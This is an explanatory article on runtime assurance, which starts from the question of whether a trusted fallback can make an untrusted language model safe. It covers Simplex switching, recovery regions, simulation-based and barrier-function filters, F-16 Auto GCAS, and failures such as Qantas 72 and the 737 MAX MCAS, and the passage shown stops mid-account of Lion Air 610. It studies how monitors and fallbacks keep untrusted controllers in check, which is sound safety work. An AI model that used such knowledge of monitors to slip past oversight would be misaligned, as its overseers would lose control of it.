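# Runtime assurance switching for language models: can a simple trusted fallback make an untrusted text generator safe?

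## What is runtime assurance switching, and why can it make an untrusted controller safe?

Runtime assurance is a way to keep a machine safe when nobody can fully verify its controller. A monitor checks the machine while it runs and overrides the controller when the machine is about to break a safety limit. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s at the Software Engineering Institute, a US defence-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In Simplex, the override switches control from the complex, untrusted controller to a simple one that engineers trust. Aircraft, road vehicles and spacecraft all use versions of the idea. Language models, the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude, are also capable but impossible to verify, which raises the question of whether the same switch would work for them. The answer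 depends on what the Simplex safety guarantee requires, which is easiest to see in a program that sorts a list.

### A sort that cannot come out wrong

The example comes from Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A programmer has two sorting routines. Bubble sort, which swaps neighbouring items until none are out of order, is so short that someone has formally verified it. It is also slow, and can take about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items. The other routine, ComplexFastSort, might need only about 20 million, but nobody has managed to prove that it works.

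Sha uses both. Each routine runs in its own virtual machine, so a crash in the fast one cannot damage the slow one. The fast sort can access the list only through a small verified object that lets it rearrange items but not change, add or delete them. When the fast sort finishes, the same object checks in one pass that the items are in order, which takes 999,999 comparisons for a million items. A timer also runs, set according to the fast sort's expected speed. If the fast sort finishes in time and its result passes the check, the system outputs that result. Otherwise, it uses bubble sort.

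The result is correct whatever the fast sort does. A correct answer has to contain the same items as the input, in order. The verified object only lets the fast sort rearrange the items, the check confirms that they are in order, and the timer handles a routine that never stops. Without the restriction to rearranging, a program could throw the list away, return 1, 2, 3 and pass the order check. The proof doesn't depend on how the fast sort works, so it holds for any replacement, and Sha points out that the replacement could be a human being. The delay is also bounded, since at worst the user waits for the timer, the check and a bubble sort.

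Course slides from the University of Illinois, *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, illustrate this with an exam on writing a sorting program. Joe knows bubble sort but has only a 50% chance of getting quicksort right. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. If Joe submits quicksort alone, he has an even chance of an A or an F. With the check, and bubble sort as the fallback, he is guaranteed at least a B.

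This approach relies on the fact that checking a sorted result is far simpler and takes far less computation than producing one. If the check were as complicated as the fast sort, somebody would have to verify the check, which would be about as hard as verifying the sort itself.

### Judging the state instead of the command

In most control problems, the output can't be checked this way. Nobody can certify a steering command as correct, because there is usually no specification of the correct angle at that instant. The system also can't start over. A bad sort leaves the original list intact for bubble sort to use, but once a car has moved, the fallback must continue from wherever the bad command left it. Software engineers call this forward recovery. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, Foo notes that software designers seldom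 attempted it because it looked too hard.

Sha's solution is to check the state a command would lead to, rather than whether the command is correct. The system can safely carry out a command of unknown quality if it can tell that the simple controller can still handle the resulting state. It rejects any command that might lead to a state the simple controller can't handle, and carries out the rest.

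*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides a runtime assurance system into five parts. The table lists them, with two examples in which the untrusted controller is a person. One is a hospital pump that gives morphine when the patient presses a button, which Druffel (2017) uses to explain Simplex in *A Technical History of the SEI*. The other is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter.

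| Part | Its job | Morphine pump | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | The thing under control | Pump and patient | Aircraft |
| Primary controller | Normally acts; capable but unverified | The patient, pressing the button | The pilot |
| Fallback | Simpler and trusted; takes over | Stops the morphine and alerts the nurses | Rolls the wings level and pulls up |
| Monitor | Judges whether the next step is safe | Compares the dose over a period with a limit for the patient's weight | Projects the recovery path over a map of the terrain |
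| Switching rule | Turns that judgement into a choice of controller | Cuts the patient off at the limit | Takes over when the projected path, with a buffer, meets the ground |

The F-16 system has saved lives. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The fallback pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, without having to determine why the pilot had stopped flying.

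Drawing the five parts on a whiteboard does not make a system safe, and Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify.

- **Protection.** Faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the fallback or the switching software.
- **Timeliness.** The fallback runs within its deadlines.
- **Fault tolerance.** The fallback works correctly in spite of every fault that the designers have set out to cover.

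The fallback must also be able to run in time. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) worried that a faulty program could use up processor time until the fallback had none left. They proposed counting the cycles the program uses or giving the fallback higher priority from the start. Neural networks have made the timing problem worse. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the software and graphics chips that run them are designed for good average speed rather than for the worst case, so their outputs can arrive with highly variable delays. A later version of Simplex protects the fallback more strictly by putting it on a separate programmable chip, where it keeps running even if the main operating system crashes.

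### The car and the wall

Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car driving straight at a wall to define exactly what "a state the fallback can still handle" means.

The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no safety limit at this moment. For the car, that means every combination of distance and speed in which it has not hit the wall. The *recovery region* is the smaller set of states from which the fallback can keep the car inside the constraint set from then on.

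Suppose the fallback is full braking, which takes 1 unit off the speed in every unit of time. From speed *v* the car needs a time *v* to stop. Its average speed on the way is *v*/2, so it covers a distance of *v*²/2. If the wall is at distance *d*, the car can stop in time exactly when

*v*² ≤ 2*d*.

At distance 8, the highest safe speed is therefore 4. A car at distance 8 and speed 5 has not hit anything or broken any limit, but it needs 12.5 units to stop and has only 8. Even if it brakes fully from that instant, it hits the wall two time units later at speed 3. A monitor that waits for a broken limit therefore switches too late. It should instead check that letting the complex controller act now will not prevent the simple one from ensuring safety later. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, states this test.

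In the worst case, the primary controller commands full acceleration (1 unit of speed per unit of time) at every step. The car starts at distance 8 and speed 2. Before each step, the monitor calculates the distance and speed that would result from the command and checks them against the inequality.

| Step | Distance and speed now | Where accelerating would lead | Recoverable? | Who acts | Distance and speed after |
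|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 2 | 5.5, 3 | Yes (9 ≤ 11) | Primary controller | 5.5, 3 |
| 2 | 5.5, 3 | 2, 4 | No (16 > 4) | Fallback | 3, 2 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 0.5, 3 | No (9 > 1) | Fallback | 1.5, 1 |
| 4 | 1.5, 1 | 0, 2 | No (4 > 0) | Fallback | 1, 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 1 | Yes (1 ≤ 1) | Primary controller | 0.5, 1 |
| 6 | 0.5, 1 | Through the wall | No | Fallback | 0, 0 |

The car stops without crashing, its bumper touching the wall, and the monitor rejects every further demand. The ride is terrible, and a real design would add a margin and probably not hand control back to such a driver at step 5.

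The general proof is by induction over steps. The system starts inside the recovery region. If the proposed command would keep it there, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the fallback acts, and by definition the fallback keeps a recoverable state recoverable. Either way the next state is in the region, and by induction so is every later state. Because the region lies wholly within the constraint set, the system always satisfies the constraints. The proof uses no property of the primary controller, so it gives a generator-independent guarantee, a safety bound that holds whatever the primary controller proposes. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verification gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller.

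The recovery region depends on the fallback. With brakes half as strong, the condition becomes *v*² ≤ *d*, and the top safe speed at distance 8 drops from 4 to about 2.8. The monitor then has to interrupt the primary controller more often. Engineers also have to work out the region, which is harder for most plants than for a car on a straight line. For systems with well-behaved equations, they can use Sha's 2001 method, which treats the limits as the flat faces of a many-sided solid, and find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside. The fallback keeps any state within that ellipsoid from leaving it and steers the state towards the target, so the ellipsoid's surface can serve as the switching boundary. Where no precise model exists, as is common in chemical processing, engineers might have to map the region by experiment.

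The proof is also about a model of the plant, and the real plant may differ. The inequality doesn't guarantee safety if the road is icy or the distance sensor is wrong. Crenshaw makes the same point about the early Simplex prototype, which balanced a pole on a moving cart and could not have kept it upright with a corrupt sensor. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) write in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many papers on Simplex, including the original ones, assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. Without the verification, they argue, every safety guarantee is lost. Their logic is right, because the second case of the induction above depends entirely on the fallback.

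### Where the idea came from

Simplex was originally meant to help factories that were afraid to update their software. Sha and colleagues opened their 1995 report with a plant whose managers turned down a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code had shut the plant down. The standard protection at the time was to have several computers vote on each output, but this did not help with upgrades. If only a minority of the computers ran the new software, the rest outvoted them however good it was, and if a majority ran it, a bug could take down the system. Simplex let new software run immediately, with the old software ready to take over. For demonstrations, the institute used the pole on the cart and invited the audience to rewrite the controller, bugs included, while it ran. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh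 and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

Sha's 2001 article, the usual citation for the idea, argues that the backup should be *simple*, not just different. In its model, software of complexity *C* on which a team spends effort *E* works for a mission of fixed length with probability e^(−*C*/*E*). With *C* = 1 and *E* = 10, one program is about 90% reliable. If three teams share the same effort and each writes a full version, each version is only 74% reliable, and a majority vote among them is 83% reliable, which is worse than the single program. If half the effort goes instead to a backup a tenth as complex, the main program is 82% reliable and the backup 98%. The pair fails only when both fail, so it is about 99.6% reliable.

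That last figure assumes a perfect test for when the main program has gone wrong and that the two programs fail independently. Foo reports Sha's own caution that such assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The order check provides the perfect test for sorting, and the inequality provides it for the car.

Sha's large working example is the Boeing 777, whose flight computers hold two sets of control laws. The normal set, written for the 777, is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary set derives from the laws of the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal laws, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary laws can stabilise, which is equivalent to a recovery region. Trust in the 747 laws has a different source from trust in bubble sort. Sha calls the 747 laws simple because they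 are mature and well understood, and trusts them because of their decades of service, whereas Maderbacher and colleagues would want a proof. Either approach requires a fallback that is old or small enough to understand thoroughly.

Druffel sums up the principle as "to use, but not depend on" the complex component. In the current literature, that component is often a neural network steering a vehicle. A language model is also a neural network, but it produces text rather than steering commands.

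### How a language model produces text

A language model works in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary commonly contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At every step, the model takes in the *prefix*, which is the user's prompt plus all the tokens produced so far, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. For example, after "The car stopped just before the", it might give 40% to "wall", 15% to "line", and tiny amounts to thousands of others. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*, and adds it to the end of the prefix. The model runs again on the longer prefix, and the process repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the answer or the text reaches a length limit.

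Because tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Each drawn token becomes part of the input for all later ones. The basic loop only adds text, so if the model writes a wrong first sentence, it can correct the error in the second but can't remove the first.

An answer of several hundred tokens can take many seconds to finish, so chat services usually stream it, sending tokens to the reader's screen as the model produces them. The reader may have read the opening paragraph and copied it elsewhere before the model has written the last one. A service can instead hold some tokens back for checking, but this delays the text.

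## When does control pass to the fallback, and when does it pass back?

A chat service that checks an answer while streaming it has to decide when to step in, and then whether the original model may continue. Control engineers have worked on both decisions for decades. Hobbs and colleagues give two standard algorithms for stepping in. Each begins with a *probe step*, which calculates the state that the primary controller's command would lead to before carrying it out. The next step is to check whether the fallback could still keep the system safe starting from that state. Engineers can work this out in advance, or the system can simulate it on the spot.

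### Computing the recovery region in advance

The region-based filter needs a recovery region that engineers have computed beforehand. At every step it runs the same routine:

1. Calculate the next state under the primary controller's command.
2. If that state lies in the region, carry out the command.
3. If it does not, carry out the fallback's command.

The car approaching the wall used this filter, with *v*² ≤ 2*d* as its region. The induction that proved the car safe works for any region that is *invariant* under the fallback, meaning the fallback never takes the system out of it.

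At run time, this takes one prediction and one look-up. Most of the computation happens earlier, when finding an invariant region. If the plant's equations are polynomials, software can search for one automatically, which takes a moderate to large amount of computation. But these methods work poorly with many variables, and the regions they find can be far smaller than the true one. A region that is too small is still safe, but it makes the fallback interrupt commands that would have done no harm.

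Engineers may also switch at a boundary somewhat inside the true one, so that a gust of wind doesn't push the system past the point where the fallback can recover it. This margin must also cover the time between checks. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA (2024) formalized Simplex in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They assume that the monitor looks at the plant only at intervals, as real monitors do. In their example, a vehicle heads for a wall, and they assume nothing about its controller except its maximum acceleration. The worst case is a check just before the vehicle crosses the switching boundary, because the vehicle can then accelerate for a whole interval before the next check. The boundary must be far enough from the wall for the vehicle to brake in time even then. Slagel and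 colleagues report that attempting the proof was crucial to discovering how long the interval could be.

Their general rule splits the proof that the system is safe into three smaller proofs. The system must start safe. If the primary controller starts in any safe state and runs until a check fails, it must leave the system safe and in a state the fallback can take over from. The fallback must then keep the system safe.

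### Simulating the fallback on the spot

The simulation-based filter doesn't need a map of the whole recovery region. It needs only a small *safe set*, a group of states in which the fallback can keep the system indefinitely. For a car this could be standing still, for an aeroplane circling at a safe height, and for a spacecraft following a safe orbit. The routine is longer:

1. Calculate the next state under the primary controller's command.
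2. From that state, simulate the fallback for *N* steps.
3. If no simulated state breaks a limit and the last one lies in the safe set, carry out the command.
4. Otherwise, carry out the fallback's command.

The proof has to show that a simulation of limited length protects the system indefinitely. Suppose the current state has passed the test. The fallback then has a checked path through states *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ that breaks no limit and ends in the safe set. If the primary controller's next command fails the test, the fallback acts and the system moves to *x*₁. The path from *x*₁ drops the first state of the old path and adds one at the end. The old path ended in the safe set, which the fallback never leaves, so the added state is also in that set and *x*₁ passes the test. If the command passes, the system moves to a state that the filter has just checked. In both cases, the system still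 has a checked path to the safe set.

This filter does most of its computation at run time because it repeats the simulation at every step. Its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go. A simulation that checks only separate instants can miss a violation between two of them, so engineers use finer time steps or tighter limits. If disturbances matter, the filter has to calculate and check every state they could produce, rather than a single simulated path. But it adapts easily. When a new obstacle appears, engineers update the simulation, whereas a region-based filter needs a new region.

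Many designs mix the two approaches. The more engineers enlarge the safe set in advance, the shorter the simulation needs to be. When Hobbs and colleagues ran both filters on a model of the car and the wall, with ten checks a second, the two behaved almost identically. The choice hardly matters on a problem that simple, but simulation may be the only practical option for a plant with dozens of variables.

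### Storing the last plan that passed

The simulation-based filter produces a complete path to safety at every step and then throws it away. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, keep it. As a result, nobody has to verify the fallback at all. In their design the fallback is a planner, possibly a faulty one, and each cycle goes as follows:

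1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The planner adds further commands to make a plan that starts with the proposed one.
3. The monitor checks the plan. If it passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, the stored plan remains.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list.

A plan passes only if it is *permanently safe*. Under every disturbance the model allows, the system must stay within its limits while it follows the plan, and afterwards if it repeats the last command forever.

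The first of the paper's two theorems guarantees that the system never breaks a limit, whatever the two controllers produce, as long as it starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof is again by induction. Every command comes from the stored plan. After the system carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe plan.

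A monitor that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem, and the system would simply follow its first plan forever. The second theorem, on *transparency*, therefore gives conditions under which every command from the primary controller goes through:

- Each command leads to a state from which some permanently safe plan exists.
- The planner always finds a permanently safe plan starting with the proposed command if there is one.
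- The monitor accepts every permanently safe plan.

Few real planners are that good, so the theorem is more useful as a list of things to check when the primary controller keeps losing control to the fallback.

The stored plan also covers the case where a component hangs. If the planner doesn't respond, or the monitor's check takes too long, a timer expires and the system continues with the stored plan.

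The larger of the paper's two case studies put simulated F-16 fighters on a collision course. They started evenly spaced on a circle, facing the centre at 807 feet per second, and the primary controller sent each one straight across. The monitor required them to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The planner used neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original look-up table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The researchers had reason to distrust the planner because the compression loses information and most analysis of the system had covered only two aircraft at a time. In the first stored plan, every aircraft flew in clockwise circles forever.

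| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly much closer to their intended lines. With 15 aircraft, they flew in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In the other case study, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle in the same way. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, but all 12 robots reached their targets without a collision.

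These results show that two unreliable controllers can make a safe system, at least in simulation. The monitor checked each plan with the same flight model that moved the aircraft, so the results don't test whether that model is right. The simulation may also be too slow for real aircraft. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft on a laptop, so simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another takes about 16 seconds, but the system chooses a new command every two seconds. A version for real aircraft would need faster code or more processors, or it would spend much of its time on stored plans.

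Checking each plan at run time can therefore replace verifying the planner, which qualifies Maderbacher and colleagues' warning that Simplex guarantees nothing without a verified fallback. The guarantee then depends on trusting the monitor, the model and the first plan.

### Handing control back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the original Simplex, a primary controller that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it by hand. This is *latched switching*, in which the fallback keeps control until a separate release condition is met. A latched system can also release control after a fixed time or once the system reaches a particular state. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the alarm clears.

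Unlatched switching lets the primary controller do as much as possible, but control tends to alternate rapidly between the two controllers. The fallback pulls the system just inside the boundary, then the primary controller pushes it out again, as happened to the car at the end of its run. Engineers call this *chatter*. It wears out motors and valves, interrupts other equipment and makes passengers uncomfortable. One cure is hysteresis, which means using a stricter condition for returning control to the primary controller than for taking it away. Another is to blend the two controllers' commands as the system nears the boundary.

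Phan and colleagues tried two return rules. The first simulates the primary controller for a number of steps and returns control to it if it would not trigger another switch in that time. The second waits until the system is a set distance from the switching boundary. They used the second for a small simulated rover. With their settings, the fallback takes over from the primary controller when the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second and the next command would bring it within 41 centimetres of an obstacle. The primary controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away. Because of this gap, at least four time steps pass before another switch can happen.

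Both rules preserve the safety guarantee as long as the return and alarm conditions never hold at the same time, so designers can choose a rule based on performance alone.

A primary controller that regains control unchanged may repeat its mistake, so Neural Simplex, the system that Phan and colleagues built, retrains it first. While the fallback is in control, the primary controller, a neural network, runs in *shadow mode*: it keeps proposing commands, and the system simulates their effects without carrying them out. The network learns from these simulations by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller to earn higher scores. Any command that would have triggered a switch gets a large penalty. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the primary controller, so retraining it during operation doesn't weaken the guarantee.

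The rover made 10,000 runs, and control passed to the fallback in 456 of them. That gave the network about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested it without any fallback, from 1,000 starting points:

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Would have triggered a switch | 100 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

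Continuing the ordinary training with 3 million more samples helped less. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so part of the gain may come from learning that particular layout.

The researchers also retrained a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can only turn the pump off, because nothing can take back an excessive dose. They deliberately began with a badly trained network. It triggered a switch to the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs and none of the remaining 9,600.

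In a separate experiment with a pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks by replacing each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and having the network learn from the replacement. They trained others by penalizing the network for its own unrecoverable commands. When they removed the fallback, the first group produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while the second group produced none. Training had given the first group no information about what was wrong with the commands that the fallback replaced.

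### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A switch chooses between the primary controller's command and the fallback's, which is often drastic. A car going slightly too fast may need only gentle braking, but Simplex brakes fully. The main alternative is a filter that looks for the safe command closest to the one the primary controller proposed.

To build one, engineers describe the safe region with a function *h* of the state. It is positive inside the region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The filter then limits how fast *h* may fall:

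d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is an increasing function that engineers choose, with α(0) = 0. The inequality lets *h* fall quickly deep inside the region, where *h* is large, but only slowly near the boundary. On the boundary *h* can't fall at all, so the system can't cross. The function *h* is a *control barrier function* if, at every state in the region, the plant can carry out at least one command that satisfies the inequality. The filter picks the command that satisfies it with the smallest squared distance from the proposed command. When the plant's equations are linear in the command, this is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

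For the car, *h* can be 2*d* − *v*². With α(*h*) = *h*, a filter that receives a command for full acceleration at distance 5.5 and speed 3 applies two-thirds of full braking, whereas Simplex applied full braking.

Hobbs and colleagues compared switching with smallest-correction filters on the same model. The correcting filters intervened more gradually and kept the system slightly further from the boundary, because the inequality starts to restrict commands before the system reaches it. These filters avoid chatter but need more computation and a more complicated algorithm. Of the types tested, only the correcting filter with a region computed in advance needs no fallback controller. However, finding a suitable *h* is about as hard as computing the recovery region.

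Mehmood and colleagues object that the optimisation may have no solution at some step, or the computer may find a poor one, making the system unsafe. With a true control barrier function, a safe command always exists inside the region, so the objection matters when the model of the system is slightly wrong or a disturbance has pushed the system outside the region. Hobbs and colleagues themselves recommend a backup controller for when the filter finds no solution.

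Corrections also have a drawback when a person is in charge, because people tend to trust automatic manoeuvres they recognise, and the filter may produce a movement nobody has seen before. This was one reason for the simple fallback on the F-16.

### How the F-16 decides

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, uses simulation-based switching. It projects the path the fallback would fly over the terrain if it took over now. The fallback is a roll and pull-up that reaches five times the force of gravity. The switch is latched only briefly, with the fallback keeping control until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground and then returning it to the pilot.

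The fallback always makes the same manoeuvre. Another might work better in a particular valley, but engineers could verify a single manoeuvre in advance, and pilots already knew this one from training. The related system for avoiding mid-air collisions evaluates nine manoeuvres. A system with several manoeuvres can wait until only one still works, then use it just before it is too late.

The designers ranked their requirements in an order that looks backwards for a safety system:

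1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

"Do no harm" comes first because the fallback itself can cause a crash. If the navigation equipment fails, for example, the fallback could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore stays inactive when equipment it needs has failed, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, and during refuelling in the air. Under "do not interfere", it also stays inactive during landings. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off. The invariance argument doesn't hold under these exceptions, because the fallback won't act even if the next state is unrecoverable. The designers tolerated this, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the order of priorities was critical to getting the system accepted.

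To make "do not interfere" measurable, the engineers defined the *time available* as how much longer a recovery could be delayed before it would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From the results, the engineers settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up before the time available fell below that, so a later takeover doesn't count as a nuisance. Aviation Today (2018) gives the same reasoning.

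The system thus has a window of a second and a half between acting so early that it annoys pilots and acting too late to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to interventions that come too early. They propose a control barrier function that adapts to flight conditions, which would apply the smallest-correction approach to the same problem.

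In the rescue over Arizona in May 2016, the student pilot was unconscious as his aircraft dived. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him by radio to recover as he fell through 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 feet and a third time at 9,000 feet. The system took over only at the third call. Acting 3,500 feet higher would have been safer for him, but a conscious pilot diving on purpose would have found such an early takeover intolerable. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder than the fallback was pulling.

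A *false alarm* is a switch when there is no danger, and a *missed detection* is a failure to switch when there is. The engineers had good reason to worry about annoying pilots with false alarms. During development, one pilot remarked that a single false fly-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, after which it would miss every danger. For other machines, missed detections matter more. A lift door that fails to detect a person can injure them, whereas one that keeps reopening for no reason is only an inconvenience.

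Testing had to show that false alarms were rare and recoveries reliable. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command describes 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failures. The 2016 rescue was the fourth in service. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, now credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor, the head of the company's Israeli division, gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy was also about to start fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. The company's count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any fly-ups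 it should not have made.

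## How has runtime assurance failed in aircraft and rockets?

The safety proofs for runtime assurance assume that the monitor's estimate of the system's state is correct and that the fallback works when it takes over. Investigators have documented several accidents in which one of these assumptions was false. The systems involved resembled Simplex in that an automatic rule overrode the pilots or passed control to a backup, but they were not Simplex designs, which have a verified fallback and a proven switching boundary.

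Most of these accidents involve the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the air no longer follows the wing, lift drops and the aircraft *stalls*. Lowering the nose reduces the angle, so automatic stall protection pushes the nose down, which is dangerous if the angle was not too high.

### Protection that acts on false readings

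Airbus airliners have flight envelope protection, software that stops the pilots from flying too slowly, too steeply or at too high an angle of attack. The same computers carry out the pilots' commands and limit them, and there is no separate, simpler fallback, so this protection is closer to a smallest-correction filter than to Simplex.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). The unit's processor had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, so that an altitude, for example, could arrive labelled as an angle of attack. Two minutes later the flight computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less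 than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed within three minutes, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The computers checked for bad data by comparing the angles from all three units. They normally used the average of the first two, but if either of those differed greatly from the others, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This handled almost every false reading, but it failed when one unit produced several spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

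Airbus did not find this flaw in its reviews, tests and simulations in the early 1990s. The flaw is known to have pitched an aircraft down only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister the A340. Even so, the ATSB concluded that the flaw was rare enough to meet the certification rules for a failure of that severity. Certification limits how often such a failure may happen, whereas the Simplex proof rules it out as long as the state information is correct.

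Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the maker of the air data unit improved its self-test. The new algorithm matters more, because nobody established what triggered the fault in the unit.

Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao on 5 November 2014. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, gives Airbus's analysis of what followed. Eight minutes after take-off, in air at −35 °C, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze. For the next hour and a half, the aircraft's computers used a value of about 4.5°, regardless of the actual angle of attack.

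That figure was harmless at first, but the angle at which the protection activates gets smaller as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. When the A321 reached 67.5% of that speed, the threshold had fallen to 4.2°. The threshold is one degree higher when the autopilot is on. The captain noticed that the protection band on the speed display was rising unusually fast, and the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. This removed the extra degree, and the protection immediately pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet below where the descent had begun.

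The protection could not correct itself. Lowering the nose normally reduces the measured angle until the protection eases off, but a frozen sensor's reading does not change. Diving also makes the aircraft faster, which lowers the threshold further.

Voting between the sensors made things worse. About a minute after the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the computers rejected the only sensor still working because it disagreed with the two frozen ones. Voting works when one sensor fails, but two that fail in the same way outvote the correct one. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an earlier flight near Perpignan on which the same two sensors stopped moving because water from a rinse three days earlier had frozen inside them.

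For nearly an hour, the Lufthansa crew had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. They exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground, who concluded from the transmitted readings that two sensors might be frozen and suggested turning off air data units. The crew turned off one unit, and because the computers had already rejected another, the controls switched to *alternate law*, a mode with fewer protections. The nose-down push stopped, the autopilot worked again, and the crew landed safely.

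In December 2014 Airbus made this remedy an official procedure, and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made it mandatory the next day. Crews who meet the problem must switch off two of the three air data units. Airbus warned that otherwise the nose might keep dropping even with the stick fully back. The procedure lets pilots recover from a false alarm but doesn't prevent one. In March 2015 BFU reported that Airbus considered the procedure provisional and was working on a final solution.

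### An override with too much authority

Boeing gave the 737 MAX the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to improve handling at high angles of attack when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It only adjusted the handling and had no recovery region, so it was not a Simplex fallback. But it could oppose the pilots' inputs. On other 737s, pulling back on the control column stops any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled that cut-out while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when the pilot was pulling back.

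The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only the one connected to the active flight computer. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes what happened when that sensor was wrong. On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with one that read 21° too high. The test after installation should have caught the error, but didn't. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated repeatedly until the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor. They landed safely and reported some of the faults, but not that they had switched off the motor.

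Another crew flew the aircraft the next morning, as Lion Air Flight 610. A stall warning shook the captain's control column from the moment the nose lifted, and the displays showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control wheels, which also tilt the stabiliser. But using the switches reset MCAS, and if the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds later, it started again. It activated more than two dozen times in the last six and a half minutes.

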